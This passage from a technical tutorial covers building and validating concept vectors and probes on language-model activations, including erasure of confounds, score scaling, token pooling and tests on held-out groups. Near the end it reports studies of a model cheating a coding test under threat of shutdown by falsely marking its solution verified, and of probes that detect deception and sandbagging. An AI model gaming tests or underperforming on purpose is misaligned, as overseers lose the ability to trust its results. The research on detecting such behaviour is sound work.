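Here μ is the average of all activations. W is a *whitening* matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. P keeps only the whitened directions that correlate with the factor. The formula finds the part of each activation that correlates with the factor, converts it back to the original scale and subtracts it.

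For a factor with two groups, this reduces to

r(a) = a − [w · (a − μ) / (w · δ)] δ

where δ is the difference in means between the groups and w = C⁻¹δ is the covariance-corrected direction. The covariance-corrected direction estimates how much of the factor a text contains, and the difference in means determines what to subtract.

In the example, δ is (0, 2) and w is proportional to (−0.8, 1). If the overall average is zero, a text at (g, s) moves to (g, 0.8g). Its grief stays the same, and its ornateness becomes the value predicted from its grief. The flawed grief vector (0.8, 0.6) now gives a score of 0.8g + 0.48g = 1.28g, which depends only on grief. Setting every text's ornateness to zero would also equalize the group averages, but with groups of equal size the mean squared change would be 2 instead of 1.36.

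LEACE also works for numerical factors such as word count. It guarantees that no linear regression on the edited activations predicts the word count better than always guessing the average.

In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) applied LEACE to text embeddings, the lists of numbers that search engines use to compare documents. In a multilingual collection, the embeddings of documents in the same language tended to be near each other, whatever the documents were about. After erasing language information from the embeddings, the share of searches that returned the matching document first rose from 0.18 to 0.83.

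### What the guarantee leaves out

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and nonlinear ones often recover the erased factor easily. The table gives the AUROC for recovering an erased factor from data the eraser was not fitted on. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (Kiepura, Ash and colleagues, 2026) used text embeddings, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used image embeddings.

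| Study | Erased factor | Linear classifier | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiepura and colleagues | Language of Swiss court summaries | 0.577 | 0.923 |
| Kiepura and colleagues | Source of US Supreme Court summaries | 0.615 | 0.880 |
| He and colleagues | Attributes of faces, four models | 0.538–0.554 | 0.863–0.903 |

This is less serious for concept scores, because a dot product is linear, so its average can't differ between the style groups in the fitted data. Cosine similarity can bring a difference back, because dividing by the activation's length is not a linear operation. The spread of scores can also differ between groups even when the averages are equal. If ornate texts have more extreme scores than plain ones, more of them may pass a high threshold.

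Some erasure methods are nonlinear. After the erasure in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), three kinds of nonlinear classifier identified the gender in short biographies only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points more often than always guessing the more common one, but they still identified the profession 73 to 75% of the time. Another kind of classifier might recover more information about gender. *LEACE* conjectures that no method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the data, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

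Fan and colleagues treat an embedding as the sum of its content, labeled confounders, unlabeled confounders, and noise. Erasure removes only the labeled confounders, so the unlabeled ones also remain. If the content is related to the labeled confounders, erasing them may distort the content too.

The guarantee covers only the data used to fit the eraser. On those data, a linear classifier gets an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so that score is not evidence that the erasure works on new data. The linear results in the table are above 0.5 because they come from new data. He et al. show that the remaining squared error grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples. A few hundred texts are therefore too few for reliable erasure in a space with thousands of dimensions.

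### Tests on language-model activations

Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, tested erasure on three language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each of seven traits, including sycophancy, humor and apathy, they collected activations from answers written under instructions to show the trait or its opposite. They fitted the eraser on 120 activations, trained a new linear probe on another 40 and tested it on a final 40, with different questions in each part. These are the averages over all models and traits:

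| Treatment | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.893 | 0.928 |
| LEACE, 1 dimension | 0.663 | 0.730 |
| Random direction, 1 dimension | 0.893 | 0.927 |
| INLP, 20 dimensions | 0.669 | 0.752 |
| Random directions, 20 dimensions | 0.891 | 0.927 |

LEACE removed as much by deleting one dimension as INLP did by deleting 20, and the comparison with random directions shows that the loss of dimensions was not responsible. But the probe was still right about two-thirds of the time. Much of that remaining accuracy is probably due to estimation error, since the eraser was fitted on only 120 examples. A soft filter, which shrinks the trait's main directions without deleting them, did not change accuracy at all, because a new probe can make up for a smaller signal with larger weights.

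Ding and Zhang (2026) found in *Causal Tongue-Tie* that hiding a factor from probes is different from stopping the model, Qwen2.5-7B, from using it. They took 30 pairs of questions with cause and effect swapped and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities differed within each pair. Projecting out a single direction, computed from the differences between such pairs, shrank that gap by 96.3%. LEACE shrank it by 21.6%, less than a comparison direction from nonsense questions did (31.7%), and a random direction had no effect. The two main methods had different targets, since LEACE erases a label and the successful direction came from the pairs themselves. A researcher should choose a test that suits the purpose, which for a concept score means checking whether the score still changes with the factor on new texts.

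### When the style is part of the concept

In the regression example, clipped sentences accounted for 0.40 of a 0.50 difference in anger. Whether to subtract the 0.40 depends on why the sentences are clipped. If one model was instructed to be brief, its style has a separate cause, and 0.10 is the better estimate. If the model wrote clipped sentences because the text is angry, they are part of how the anger shows, and the full 0.50 is correct. If anger explains half of the difference in clipping and the instruction explains the other half, the researcher should subtract 0.20 and report 0.30.

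The regression gives the same numbers in all three cases, so a researcher can't use it to distinguish them. *Over-adjustment* means removing part of the effect the researcher wants to measure, and the only way to guard against it is to know how the texts were produced. Researchers can learn some of this from an experiment in which they rewrite calm texts in clipped sentences and score both versions. If one unit of style raises the score by only 0.05 in this experiment, most of the 0.20 slope arose because angrier texts are also more clipped. Subtracting 0.05 × 2 leaves 0.40.

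Erasure runs into the same problem, and He and colleagues prove that it can't be avoided whenever the factor and the concept are associated. Suppose 80% of clipped texts are angry but only 20% of flowing ones are. A perfect anger score, 1 for angry and 0 for calm, averages 0.8 for clipped texts and 0.2 for flowing ones. Erasing style requires equal averages, and the simplest way to get them is to lower every clipped text's score by 0.6:

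| Text | Perfect score | After equalizing |
|---|---|---|
| Angry, clipped | 1 | 0.4 |
| Angry, flowing | 1 | 1 |
| Calm, clipped | 0 | −0.6 |
| Calm, flowing | 0 | 0 |

For equally angry texts, the score now depends on style, though it didn't before. They prove that every linear score with equal averages either depends on style in this way or doesn't separate angry texts from calm ones.

The main case is a set of 19,237 chest X-rays. About 88% of the images with a chest tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without, because doctors use the tube to treat the condition. Erasing the tube with LEACE lowered a linear probe's AUROC for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, and collapsed lungs treated with a tube became harder to detect than untreated ones. A classifier given the diagnosis could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771.

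The researchers fixed this by erasing the difference between images with and without a tube separately within each diagnosis. This brought the probe back to 0.865 and left the tube about as hard to detect as before. The equivalent for anger is to erase the difference between clipped and flowing texts separately within the angry group and within the calm group. This follows the same logic as taking the regression slope from within each set and needs enough texts of all four kinds. It still over-adjusts if the angriest texts within the angry group are also the most clipped.

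### Colour saturation in images

Confounds can be easier to measure in images than in texts. *Colour saturation*, for example, is the vividness of a colour. A common formula for one pixel subtracts the smallest of its red, green and blue values from the largest, then divides by the largest. Grey gives 0 and pure red gives 1. If the joyful images are mostly sunny beaches and the comparison images are rainy streets, the "joy" vector will probably respond to vivid colours.

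Software can change an image's saturation without changing its subject or composition, which is much harder to do with the style of a text. Pfau and colleagues did this with a related factor, contrast. They raised the contrast of cancerous tissue in a set of microscope images so that a classifier trained on them would learn to rely on it. They then changed the contrast of individual images by 3% and recorded how the classifier's prediction changed. Since each image was compared with itself, nothing else could explain the change. Estimates of these changes from their improved concept vectors had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the actual changes, compared with −0.09 for the original method.

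Nicolson and colleagues built this control into a dataset of artificial images. The images contain simple shapes whose colour, brightness, size and texture can each vary separately, so a researcher can make striped examples with exactly the same colours as the comparison images.

The same approach corrects for saturation. Suppose one image generator's pictures average 0.30 higher for joy than another's and 0.2 higher in saturation. The researcher lowers the saturation of the first generator's pictures by 0.2 and scores them again. If their average joy score drops by 0.12, a difference of 0.18 remains at equal average saturation.

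This slope comes from an intervention, so it isn't affected by the subject matter that usually goes with vivid colours. Whether the vividness should count depends on why the pictures are vivid. The fairer figure is 0.30 if the generator chose bright colours to convey the joy it was asked for, but 0.18 if it makes every picture vivid, including the sad ones. Asking both generators for sad or neutral scenes and comparing the saturation of the results would help to decide which figure to use.

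## Putting scores on a scale that can be compared

After the correction for colour saturation, the two image generators in the last example still differed by 0.18 in their joy scores. Whether that is large depends on the length of the model's activation vectors, how much joy scores usually vary, and how the researcher combined many activations into one number. A difference of 0.18 in joy can't be compared with the same difference in anger, or with one from another model, until the researcher puts the scores on a common scale.

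### Dot product, cosine and centred cosine

The dot product of an activation with a unit vector is the activation's length times the cosine of the angle between them. Activation lengths differ between models. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) gives average lengths of 39.6 for a Llama model, 783.2 for a Qwen model and 22.7 for a Mistral model. At these lengths, the same angle would produce a dot product about 35 times as large in the Qwen model as in the Mistral one. Length also grows with depth. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell measured an average of about 940 after the first layer and 19,400 at layer 31.

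Length varies much less within one layer of one model, with a standard deviation of 9–11% of the mean in the three models above. Raw dot products can therefore be adequate for comparing texts at a single layer, but not for comparing layers or models.

Models also make little use of length, because most transformers rescale each activation to a standard length before the next component uses it. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) swapped either the directions or the lengths of activations between random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's next-word probabilities 219 times as much as swapping lengths did. When they trained sparse autoencoders with a score close to the cosine instead of the dot product, single latents predicted the label better on seven of eight tasks. The dot product was 3.5 percentage points more accurate on the eighth, sentiment, so length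 may still carry information about some concepts.

The cosine removes the effect of length, but it is sensitive to any direction that all activations share. The usual measure of this anisotropy is the average cosine between random activations, which was 0.35, 0.62 and 0.21 in the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) traced much of the effect to a few "rogue dimensions" that dominate the cosine between any two tokens. The *centred cosine* subtracts the average activation of a reference set before taking the cosine, to correct for the shared direction.

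Suppose the first axis is grief, the second is the common direction, and the average activation is (1, 10). The grief vector is (0.8, 0.6), so it still points partly along the common direction.

| Text | Activation | Dot product | Cosine | Centred cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grief | (0, 10) | 6.0 | 0.60 | −0.80 |
| Barely more grief than average | (1.1, 10) | 6.9 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Much grief | (2, 10) | 7.6 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
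| No grief, longer activation | (0, 13) | 7.8 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

The dot product ranks the long activation above the text full of grief. The cosine corrects that but squeezes all four texts into a narrow range. The centred cosine spreads them out again, but it ignores how far a text is from the average, so a text with barely more grief than average scores as high as one with much more. It also gives the long activation a positive score, because subtracting the average doesn't remove the variation along the common direction.

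A better procedure is to scale every activation to the same length, subtract the average, and take the dot product with the unit vector. The long activation then becomes (0, 10) and gets the same score as the other text that contains no grief. The researcher should treat the activations from the example texts the same way when building the vector.

A shared offset can ruin a cosine score. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) used cosines to match individual neurons with the concepts they detect. Adding 1 to every activation cut the quality of the matches from 0.90 to 0.04, out of a maximum of 1. The correlation coefficient, which equals the cosine after centring, did not change. In the dialogue study, however, centring changed the AUROC of a cosine-based classifier by less than 0.005.

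*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) recommends centring but advises against dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, because the residual stream's individual coordinates are arbitrary.

### A nearly one-directional model

In the study of twelve small models, Jeong measured anisotropy as the average cosine between activations for 20 neutral sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday." The average ranged from 0.491 in the tuned version of Mistral 7B to 0.997 in the base version of Gemma-3 1B, which is an extreme case. When two activations of equal length have a cosine of 0.997, the difference between them is only about 8% as long as either activation, and everything that distinguishes one text from the other has to be in that difference.

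When Jeong compared the cosines between each model's emotion vectors, the base Gemma model had a rank correlation of about 0.20 with every other model, including 0.19 with its own instruction-tuned version. Jeong treats this as a sign that the measurement failed, rather than as evidence that the model organizes emotions in its own way.

An obvious correction is to subtract a baseline from each model's cosines and divide by their standard deviation. Jeong tried this and then realized that it can't change the result. Take three cosines of 0.990, 0.995 and 0.999. Subtracting 0.99 and dividing by 0.01 gives 0, 0.5 and 0.9, which are in the same order, so any rank correlation stays the same. The ordinary correlation doesn't change either. For any constant a and any positive b,

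corr(a + bx, y) = b · cov(x, y) / (b · sd(x) · sd(y)) = corr(x, y)

The same holds for z-scores and for any other linear rescaling of each model's values. A correction has to change the vectors before the researcher computes the cosines, for example by projecting out the dominant directions. Jeong didn't test such a correction. Jeong recommends reporting anisotropy beside every comparison and distrusting models whose anisotropy is above about 0.95. That threshold is rough, since the tuned Gemma model, at 0.982, still correlated at 0.53 to 0.63 with the tuned models of the other five families.

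The common direction may not have caused the failure, because Jeong had already subtracted the average from the emotion vectors. The passages may still vary mostly along the dominant direction, like the long activation in the table. Numerical error is another possible cause. In 16-bit arithmetic, the base Gemma model produced invalid numbers from about layer 12 onward, and the emotion vectors came from layer 9. Repeating the extraction at higher precision would help distinguish the two explanations.

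### Z-scores and the reference set

A *z-score* expresses a score relative to a reference set of texts:

z = (score − mean of the reference scores) / (standard deviation of the reference scores)

Suppose a text scores 1.8 on both the grief vector and the anger vector.

| Reference set | Grief: mean, SD | Grief z | Anger: mean, SD | Anger z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages | 0.6, 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.9, 0.6 | 1.5 |
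| Tragedies | 1.4, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9, 0.6 | 1.5 |

The same text can have a higher z-score for grief than for anger when compared with web pages, but a higher z-score for anger when compared with tragedies. Both results are correct, so a z-score means little without a description of the reference set.

To compare the outputs of two models, a researcher should standardize both sets of scores against the same reference texts. Standardizing each model's scores against their own average would make both averages zero and erase any difference between them. If two different models read the texts, the researcher should run the same reference texts through both.

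Z-scores also correct for the effect of vector length on scores. In Hollowell's replication, the emotion vectors tended to be longer for pleasant emotions (r = 0.41), and those for "troubled", "upset" and "bitter" were among the shortest. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 doesn't fully remove the effect, because the average story for an emotion still scores higher than the average of all the stories by exactly the vector's original length. Some emotions therefore still reach higher scores than others.

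A scale with two fixed points avoids this. With μ̄ as the average activation of all the example texts and v as the concept vector before rescaling, the formula is

score = (a − μ̄) · v / (v · v)

Each concept's scale puts the average example text at 0 and the average text for that concept at 1. A text that scores 1 for both grief and anger is as far along each direction as the average text for that concept. But if the grief stories were more intense than the anger stories, equal scores don't mean equal intensity.

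Minimum–maximum scaling also has two fixed points, but they are the lowest and highest scores in the collection, so one text with an extreme score can shift every other scaled score. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* uses this scaling only for charts and sets its classification thresholds on the raw scores.

An edit of known size can make the units easier to interpret. Gangloff inserted one sentence about a mathematical concept, without naming the concept, into texts of at most 400 tokens. This raised the score by 0.15 standard deviations on average, and a language model judge could usually identify which version was more about the concept. A difference of 0.15 between two sets of similar outputs would therefore correspond to about one such sentence per text. Gangloff recomputed the vector without each text before scoring that text, because including it would inflate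 its score.

### Three reasons a score stops rising

*Score saturation* occurs when a score is so near its ceiling that further increases in the concept barely raise it. Probabilities from a logistic regression probe saturate because they can't exceed 1, whereas the probe's *log-odds*, w · a + b, have no ceiling. When the log-odds rise from 0 to 2, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88, but when they rise from 4 to 6, it rises only from 0.982 to 0.998. Two sets of angry texts could therefore differ greatly in their log-odds and both have an average probability of 0.99.

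Reporting the log-odds solves this problem. *HalluTracer* (2026), which predicts whether a model's answer will be false, averages the log-odds from several fitted probes rather than their probabilities. An AUROC won't reveal the saturation because, as *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) points out, it doesn't change under any transformation that keeps the scores in order. For probes that classify text into one of several emotions, it is also better to report the separate scores from before they are converted to probabilities. The probabilities must add up to 1, so a text full of both grief and anger might get 0.5 for each, while the separate scores can both be high.

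Log-odds measure how strongly the evidence favors a yes over a no. If the training labels were only yes and no, a rise in log-odds from 4 to 6 doesn't necessarily mean the text is angrier. The researcher should check whether log-odds rise with anger in texts graded by how angry they are.

Saturation can also come from taking the highest token score in each text. A calm letter with one furious sentence and a letter that is furious throughout may both have a maximum of 9. Converting these maximums to log-odds or z-scores can't recover the difference, so the researcher has to return to the token scores and use their mean, or the share of tokens above a threshold.

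In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) proved that, in a simplified model of attention, the gaps between the highest token scores grow from layer to layer at first, but eventually become small relative to the scores themselves. They argue that real models have too few layers for the scores to converge in this way. If the top scores do look alike at a late layer, an earlier one is worth trying.

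The remaining cause is that the concept may not follow a straight line in activation space. Suppose a text's activations move along an arc as its joy increases, and the score is the sine of the angle covered. Moving from 0° to 30° raises the score by 0.50, but moving from 60° to 90° raises it by only 0.13. Even a raw dot product flattens in this case, because the activations bend away from the vector.

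Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, found a curve in how an embedding model represents sentiment. They used 19,257 human-rated sentences and lines of verse, from Danish hymns to Facebook posts, and built vectors from the most positive and most negative. The neutral texts lay off the line between the two extremes. In the fiction and poetry, the positive, neutral and negative texts formed a banana-shaped cloud.

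The evidence for a curve is limited, because any three group averages that are not in line form a triangle, and the neutral sentences may differ from the others in subject matter. The study also doesn't show that scores flatten at the extremes. The straight vectors still worked fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.70 between scores and human ratings of pleasantness, even when the vector came from a different collection.

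If a concept follows a curve, the researcher can score texts of graded intensity and fit a rising curve that converts scores into ratings. This works as long as the score still rises a little at the highest intensities. If the score levels off or falls there, the researcher needs a second direction, such as the one from neutral to strongly positive texts.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

A measure of how well scores predict something, such as a correlation with human ratings, has a scale problem of its own. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every such result against two reference points. The *floor* is how well some simple inputs, such as word counts, already predict the target. The *ceiling* is how well anything could predict it from the full input. The *headroom* is the gap between them, and

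share of headroom recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg's clearest case uses small transformers that combine the results of several simulated studies. The results vary because of sampling noise, whose size the model is given, and real differences between the studies, whose size it has to estimate. Garg used a probe on the activations to predict the total weight that the studies should receive. The floor is how well the noise sizes alone predict this weight. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the weight that each source of information predicts.

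| | Original data | Noisier data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.63 / 0.81 = 0.78 | 0.31 / 0.38 = 0.82 |

The probe's result fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on the noisier data, where even a perfect calculation could reach only 0.47. As a share of the highest achievable result, the two scores are about the same, so the drop is not evidence of a worse representation.

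Garg also reanalyzed well-known probes of language models. In the Othello model, a baseline given who had placed each piece, but not which pieces had later flipped, classified squares as black, white or empty with 80% accuracy. The linear probe reached 74%, so its share of the headroom was −30%. For "mine", "yours" and empty, the floor was 81%, and the probe recovered 92% of the headroom. Probes for a user's age, gender, education and economic status were 94–98% accurate, but a classifier using short word sequences from the conversation reached 92–98%.

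For concept scores, suppose word counts predict human grief ratings with an R² of 0.40, the grief score reaches 0.55, and disagreement among the raters limits any method to 0.70. The score recovers half of the headroom (0.15 of 0.30). The ceiling is often unknown. Garg sets it to 1 in most of the language-model cases, which can only lower the share. A ceiling that is too low inflates the share, and so does a weak baseline. When the headroom is very small, small errors in the baseline or ceiling can change the share greatly.

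### Reading tokens and reading passages

Most texts have hundreds of token scores, and the rule for combining them changes which texts come out on top. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists several rules, including the mean, the maximum, and the highest average over a short moving window. Here they are for a threat score on three texts of 250 tokens:

| Text | Mean | Highest token | Highest 10-token average |
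|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly threatening throughout, every token at 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| One clear threat, 20 adjacent tokens at 3 | 0.24 | 3 | 3 |
| No threat, one stray token at 9 | 0.04 | 9 | 0.9 |

The mean doesn't separate the first two texts, and the maximum ranks the harmless one highest. The moving average scores the clear threat correctly and is largely unaffected by the stray token. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026) gets a similar effect by scoring each sentence and then taking either the mean or the most extreme value.

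The mean is the natural choice for measuring how much of a text concerns a concept. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* used paragraphs with different numbers of sentences about environmental, social or governance matters, and found that the mean-pooled probe score tracked that number better than the concept-vector score did. The data had only yes-or-no labels, so this result validates the score as a measure of quantity but not of intensity.

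Averaging can also introduce length as a confound. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes the effect in pairs of texts that are identical until the last token. Each activation depends only on the current and earlier tokens, so the activations before the last token are the same in both texts and cancel in the difference. Averaging over L tokens therefore divides the last token's difference by L. Short factual statements are typically about 19 tokens long and movie reviews about 195, so the reviews' differences shrink about ten times as much. Using the last token alone raised the AUROC of difference-in-means probes by 0.022 and did not change the AUROC of logistic probes.

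### Peak tokens and the high tail

To test what the highest token score reveals, Hollowell ran the 171 emotion vectors over 47,274 documents (25.1 million tokens) and found the token where each vector scored highest. For 52.6% of the vectors, that token was a numeral, punctuation, whitespace or a function word such as "the". Numerals were the most common, because one source replaces people's names with tags like "NAME_1" and the peaks fell on the digit. Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family peaked on the very same digit.

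Across the top 20 documents for each emotion, 148 contained the emotion's name, but the peak fell on that word in only nine of them. A patent for a combustion engine was among the top documents for both "desperate" and "surprised". In the same test, 66.0% of peaks for random directions fell on uninformative tokens, compared with 51.5% for the emotion vectors, so the problem comes partly from extreme values in general.

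For every emotion, the average story about that emotion scored higher on its vector than the average ordinary document. The gap ranged from 1.01 standard deviations to 3.86 for "playful", with a median of 2.08 across emotions. "Troubled" and "hurt" were among the weakest. If scores on ordinary text follow a bell curve, the average story scores higher than about 84% of ordinary documents for the weakest emotion, and about 98% for the median emotion.

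Hollowell built the vectors from these stories, so the high scores are unsurprising. But because the vectors are centred, a general difference between fiction and web text can't have raised all 171 scores at once.

Goldberg and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion about peaks. They find that the few tokens with the highest scores for a concept, which they call *SuperActivators*, are the most reliable evidence that the concept is present. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of actual cases that the method finds. The best possible score is 1. For photographs, the tokens are small patches of the image.

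| Collection | Highest token | Mean | Last token | Random token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays (PERSUADE) | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Texts labeled for emotion (GoEmotions) | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Photographs (COCO) | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

Most tokens inside a passage about a concept score no higher than background text, so averaging over the passage dilutes the signal. Detection was usually best with a threshold that only the top 5–10% of tokens in such passages exceeded.

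The two findings are mostly compatible, because Goldberg and colleagues ask whether a text's highest score shows that the concept is somewhere in the text, while Hollowell asks whether the highest-scoring token is itself about the concept. A high joy score on a period can correctly indicate that the sentence before it is joyful. Hollowell notes earlier evidence that models collect sentiment at punctuation and names, and found that the text around the peaks was usually emotional even when the peak token was not.

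The studies also look at very different extremes. The top 5–10% of tokens in labeled passages is a broad group, while Hollowell's peaks are single tokens out of 25 million, where a high score is most likely to be a rare accident.

The maximum is prone to errors like the engine patent, especially in long texts. Suppose each ordinary token has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the threshold. A text of 100 tokens then has about a 10% chance of a false detection, and a document of 5,000 tokens has a 99% chance. A threshold tuned on short texts will therefore produce too many false detections on long ones. For detection, the researcher should tune the threshold on texts as long as the outputs, or use a moving average that a single token can't dominate. The token with the highest score is a reasonable place to start reading, but the researcher has to read the sentences around it to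 find out what the vector responded to.

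## Testing the vector on new material and against simpler signals

The usual first test of a vector is to hold back a random fifth of the texts, build the vector from the rest, and check whether it separates the held-back texts that express the concept from those that don't. This shows whether the vector has merely fitted quirks of individual texts. But the held-back texts have the same confounds as the rest, so a grief vector built from elegies and news reports can pass the test by detecting only ornate style.

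A researcher can make the test harder by using new material in which a confound from the original examples no longer correlates with the concept. It also helps to compare the vector with a much simpler signal on the same task, such as a random direction or a word count.

### Leaving out whole groups

The researcher can leave out an entire group, such as one genre, instead of random texts, then build the vector from the other groups and score only the group left out. A cue that works only in the other genres will not help the vector score the one left out.

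Scherbakov and colleagues did this with each of the five languages, ten genres and two generators in *Feature Stories*. They also built a vector from the left-out group alone, to see whether it pointed the same way. These are the medians for three models:

| Group left out | AUROC on that group | Cosine with the group's own vector |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.997–0.999 | 0.947–0.959 |
| Genre | 0.999–1.000 | 0.914–0.920 |
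| Generator | 0.993–0.998 | 0.865–0.873 |

When trained on equal numbers of stories, vectors from the other groups did as well as vectors from the group itself. The median difference in AUROC was zero for languages and genres and at most 0.002 for generators.

The cosines show that changing the language or genre also shifts the direction, though less than changing the generator does.

The result for languages is the most reassuring, because a vector that depended on particular English or Russian words could not work on Mandarin Chinese unless the model already treats translations of a word as similar. But all the groups come from the same guidance and the same kind of paired plot. If the reward-hacking stories mention loopholes in every language and genre, a vector that only detects mentions of loopholes could still work on whichever group is left out.

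*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a 2026 study of the small model Gemma-2-2B, reports probes that failed this test. In the study's scenario, the model has failed a coding test seven times and faces shutdown if it fails again. It can cheat, for instance by setting a variable that falsely marks its solution as verified. The study's 17 conditions varied the method of cheating and the emotion vector added to the activations. Probes on the activations from before the model's answer predicted cheating with an AUROC of 0.80–0.90 in ordinary cross-validation, but they were close to chance at every layer when the test condition was missing from the training data.

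The author thinks the probes had learned to recognize the conditions. This is plausible because the cheating rate ranged from 0% to 56% across conditions. At the published rates, and assuming groups of equal size, a probe that detected only the condition would reach an AUROC of about 0.75, which would account for most, but not all, of the reported performance. The evidence is thin because it comes from one small model, and the two language-model judges agreed only moderately on which answers were cheating.

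### When the information is there but the direction is wrong

If the vector fails on a new group, the model may not represent the concept linearly there, or it may represent it along a direction that the original examples didn't reveal. Training a second probe on the new group helps to tell which.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a logistic regression probe in Llama-3.1-8B to detect deception in role-playing scenarios, then tested it on three other datasets. Two concern insider trading, and the third concerns *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming).

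| Test set | Probe trained on role-playing |
|---|---|
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 |
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 |

Probes trained with cross-validation on the test sets themselves had AUROCs between 0.869 and 0.950. They used only the first 100 principal components of the role-playing activations, so those components contained enough information to detect deception in all three datasets, but the role-playing probe had weighted them wrongly.

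Yoo and Skapars then searched for a better set of components, adding one at a time. At each step they chose the component that most improved the AUROC on the target dataset, but they fitted the weights only on role-playing data. With just 8 to 15 components, the AUROC rose to 0.929 for the insider trading reports and 0.832 for sandbagging. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full probe, which suggests that the strongest cues for deception in the role-playing data were specific to role-playing.

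This search needs labels from the target dataset, and anyone with those could train a probe on them directly. In a more useful variant, a language model read the highest- and lowest-scoring examples for each component and judged whether the contrast would hold elsewhere. Keeping the 19 best-rated components achieved most of the possible improvement for the reports, with a score of 0.881, but gave only 0.662 for sandbagging.

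A vector can depend on the format of the text as much as on its subject. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) studied *function vectors*, which are sums of the outputs of the few attention components that most help a model continue a pattern such as "hot → cold, big → small". The study extracted vectors for seven relations, including antonyms and plurals, from open-ended and multiple-choice questions. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular across the two formats. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine of 0.90, and they clustered by format instead of by relation.

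A difference in means should be less affected by format, because both sides of the contrast share the same format and much of it cancels. Function vectors involve no such subtraction, but they show that a vector can drive the model's behavior and still mostly represent format. When Opiełka and colleagues instead chose the attention components whose outputs were similar for the same relation in every format, the vectors clustered by relation. Some of the format remained, with an average cosine of 0.55 between vectors within a question type.

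The left-out group should differ from the rest of the data in the same way that the material the vector will later measure does. A researcher who plans to compare two models' answers to medical questions would learn little from leaving out fables, and more from leaving out all the text from one generator or subject area. The researcher also has to choose the layer and do any cleaning of the vector without using the left-out group, because otherwise the group is no longer new material.

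### Searching real text

Generated stories are unusually clear examples of their concepts, so Scherbakov and colleagues also searched for the concepts in ordinary text, using 128,000 conversations between users and chatbots and 128,000 passages from web pages. For each side of each pair, they ranked the texts by a weighted sum of the upper quantiles of their token scores. This ranking favors texts with a short passage that scores very high, even if the rest is irrelevant.

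They kept the top 128 texts in each ranking, marked the five strongest tokens in each text along with up to three neighbors on either side, and asked another language model whether the marked words expressed the intended side. In each run, 49–54% of the candidates had at least one passage that clearly expressed it. All 1,036 pairs had a verified example in every model from at least one of the two sources, and 920 to 953 pairs had 64 or more. Broad contrasts such as formality versus casualness did best, and specialized ones such as safe memory access versus memory errors did worst.

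This shows that the vectors respond to more than the generated stories, but it doesn't measure how accurate they are on real text.

First, the top 128 are only a thousandth of the collection. If 2,000 texts express a concept and the search finds 64 of them, it has missed 97%, and nobody has looked at the scores of the rest. Second, the success rate means little unless we know how common the concept is. Perhaps half of all web pages are formal enough for the judge to accept, and a random selection would do as well. For a rarer concept such as memory errors, a success rate of 10% would be impressive. Third, the judge was told that a detector had marked the passages and which side each was supposed to express. Mixing in passages from random texts would show how often the judge accepts passages the detector didn't select.

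To estimate false alarms and misses, raters have to label texts from the whole range of scores without seeing the scores. Suppose a threshold flags 1,280 of 128,000 texts, and raters find the concept in 60 of a sample of 100 flagged texts and in 5 of a sample of 500 unflagged ones.

| | Texts | Share with the concept | Estimated number with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,280 | 60% | 768 |
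| Not flagged | 126,720 | 1% | 1,267 |

About 60% of the texts the vector flags contain the concept, but it flags only 38% of the texts that do (768 of 2,035). The 38% is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 21% to 65%, because labeling found the concept in only five unflagged texts. Most labeling should therefore go to texts below the threshold, especially those just below it.

A high AUROC on a balanced test set doesn't show how many of a detector's alarms will be false when the concept is rare. If only 1% of texts contain a threat, a detector that catches 90% of threats and wrongly flags 5% of harmless texts will raise false alarms about 85% of the times it flags a text.

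### Random directions

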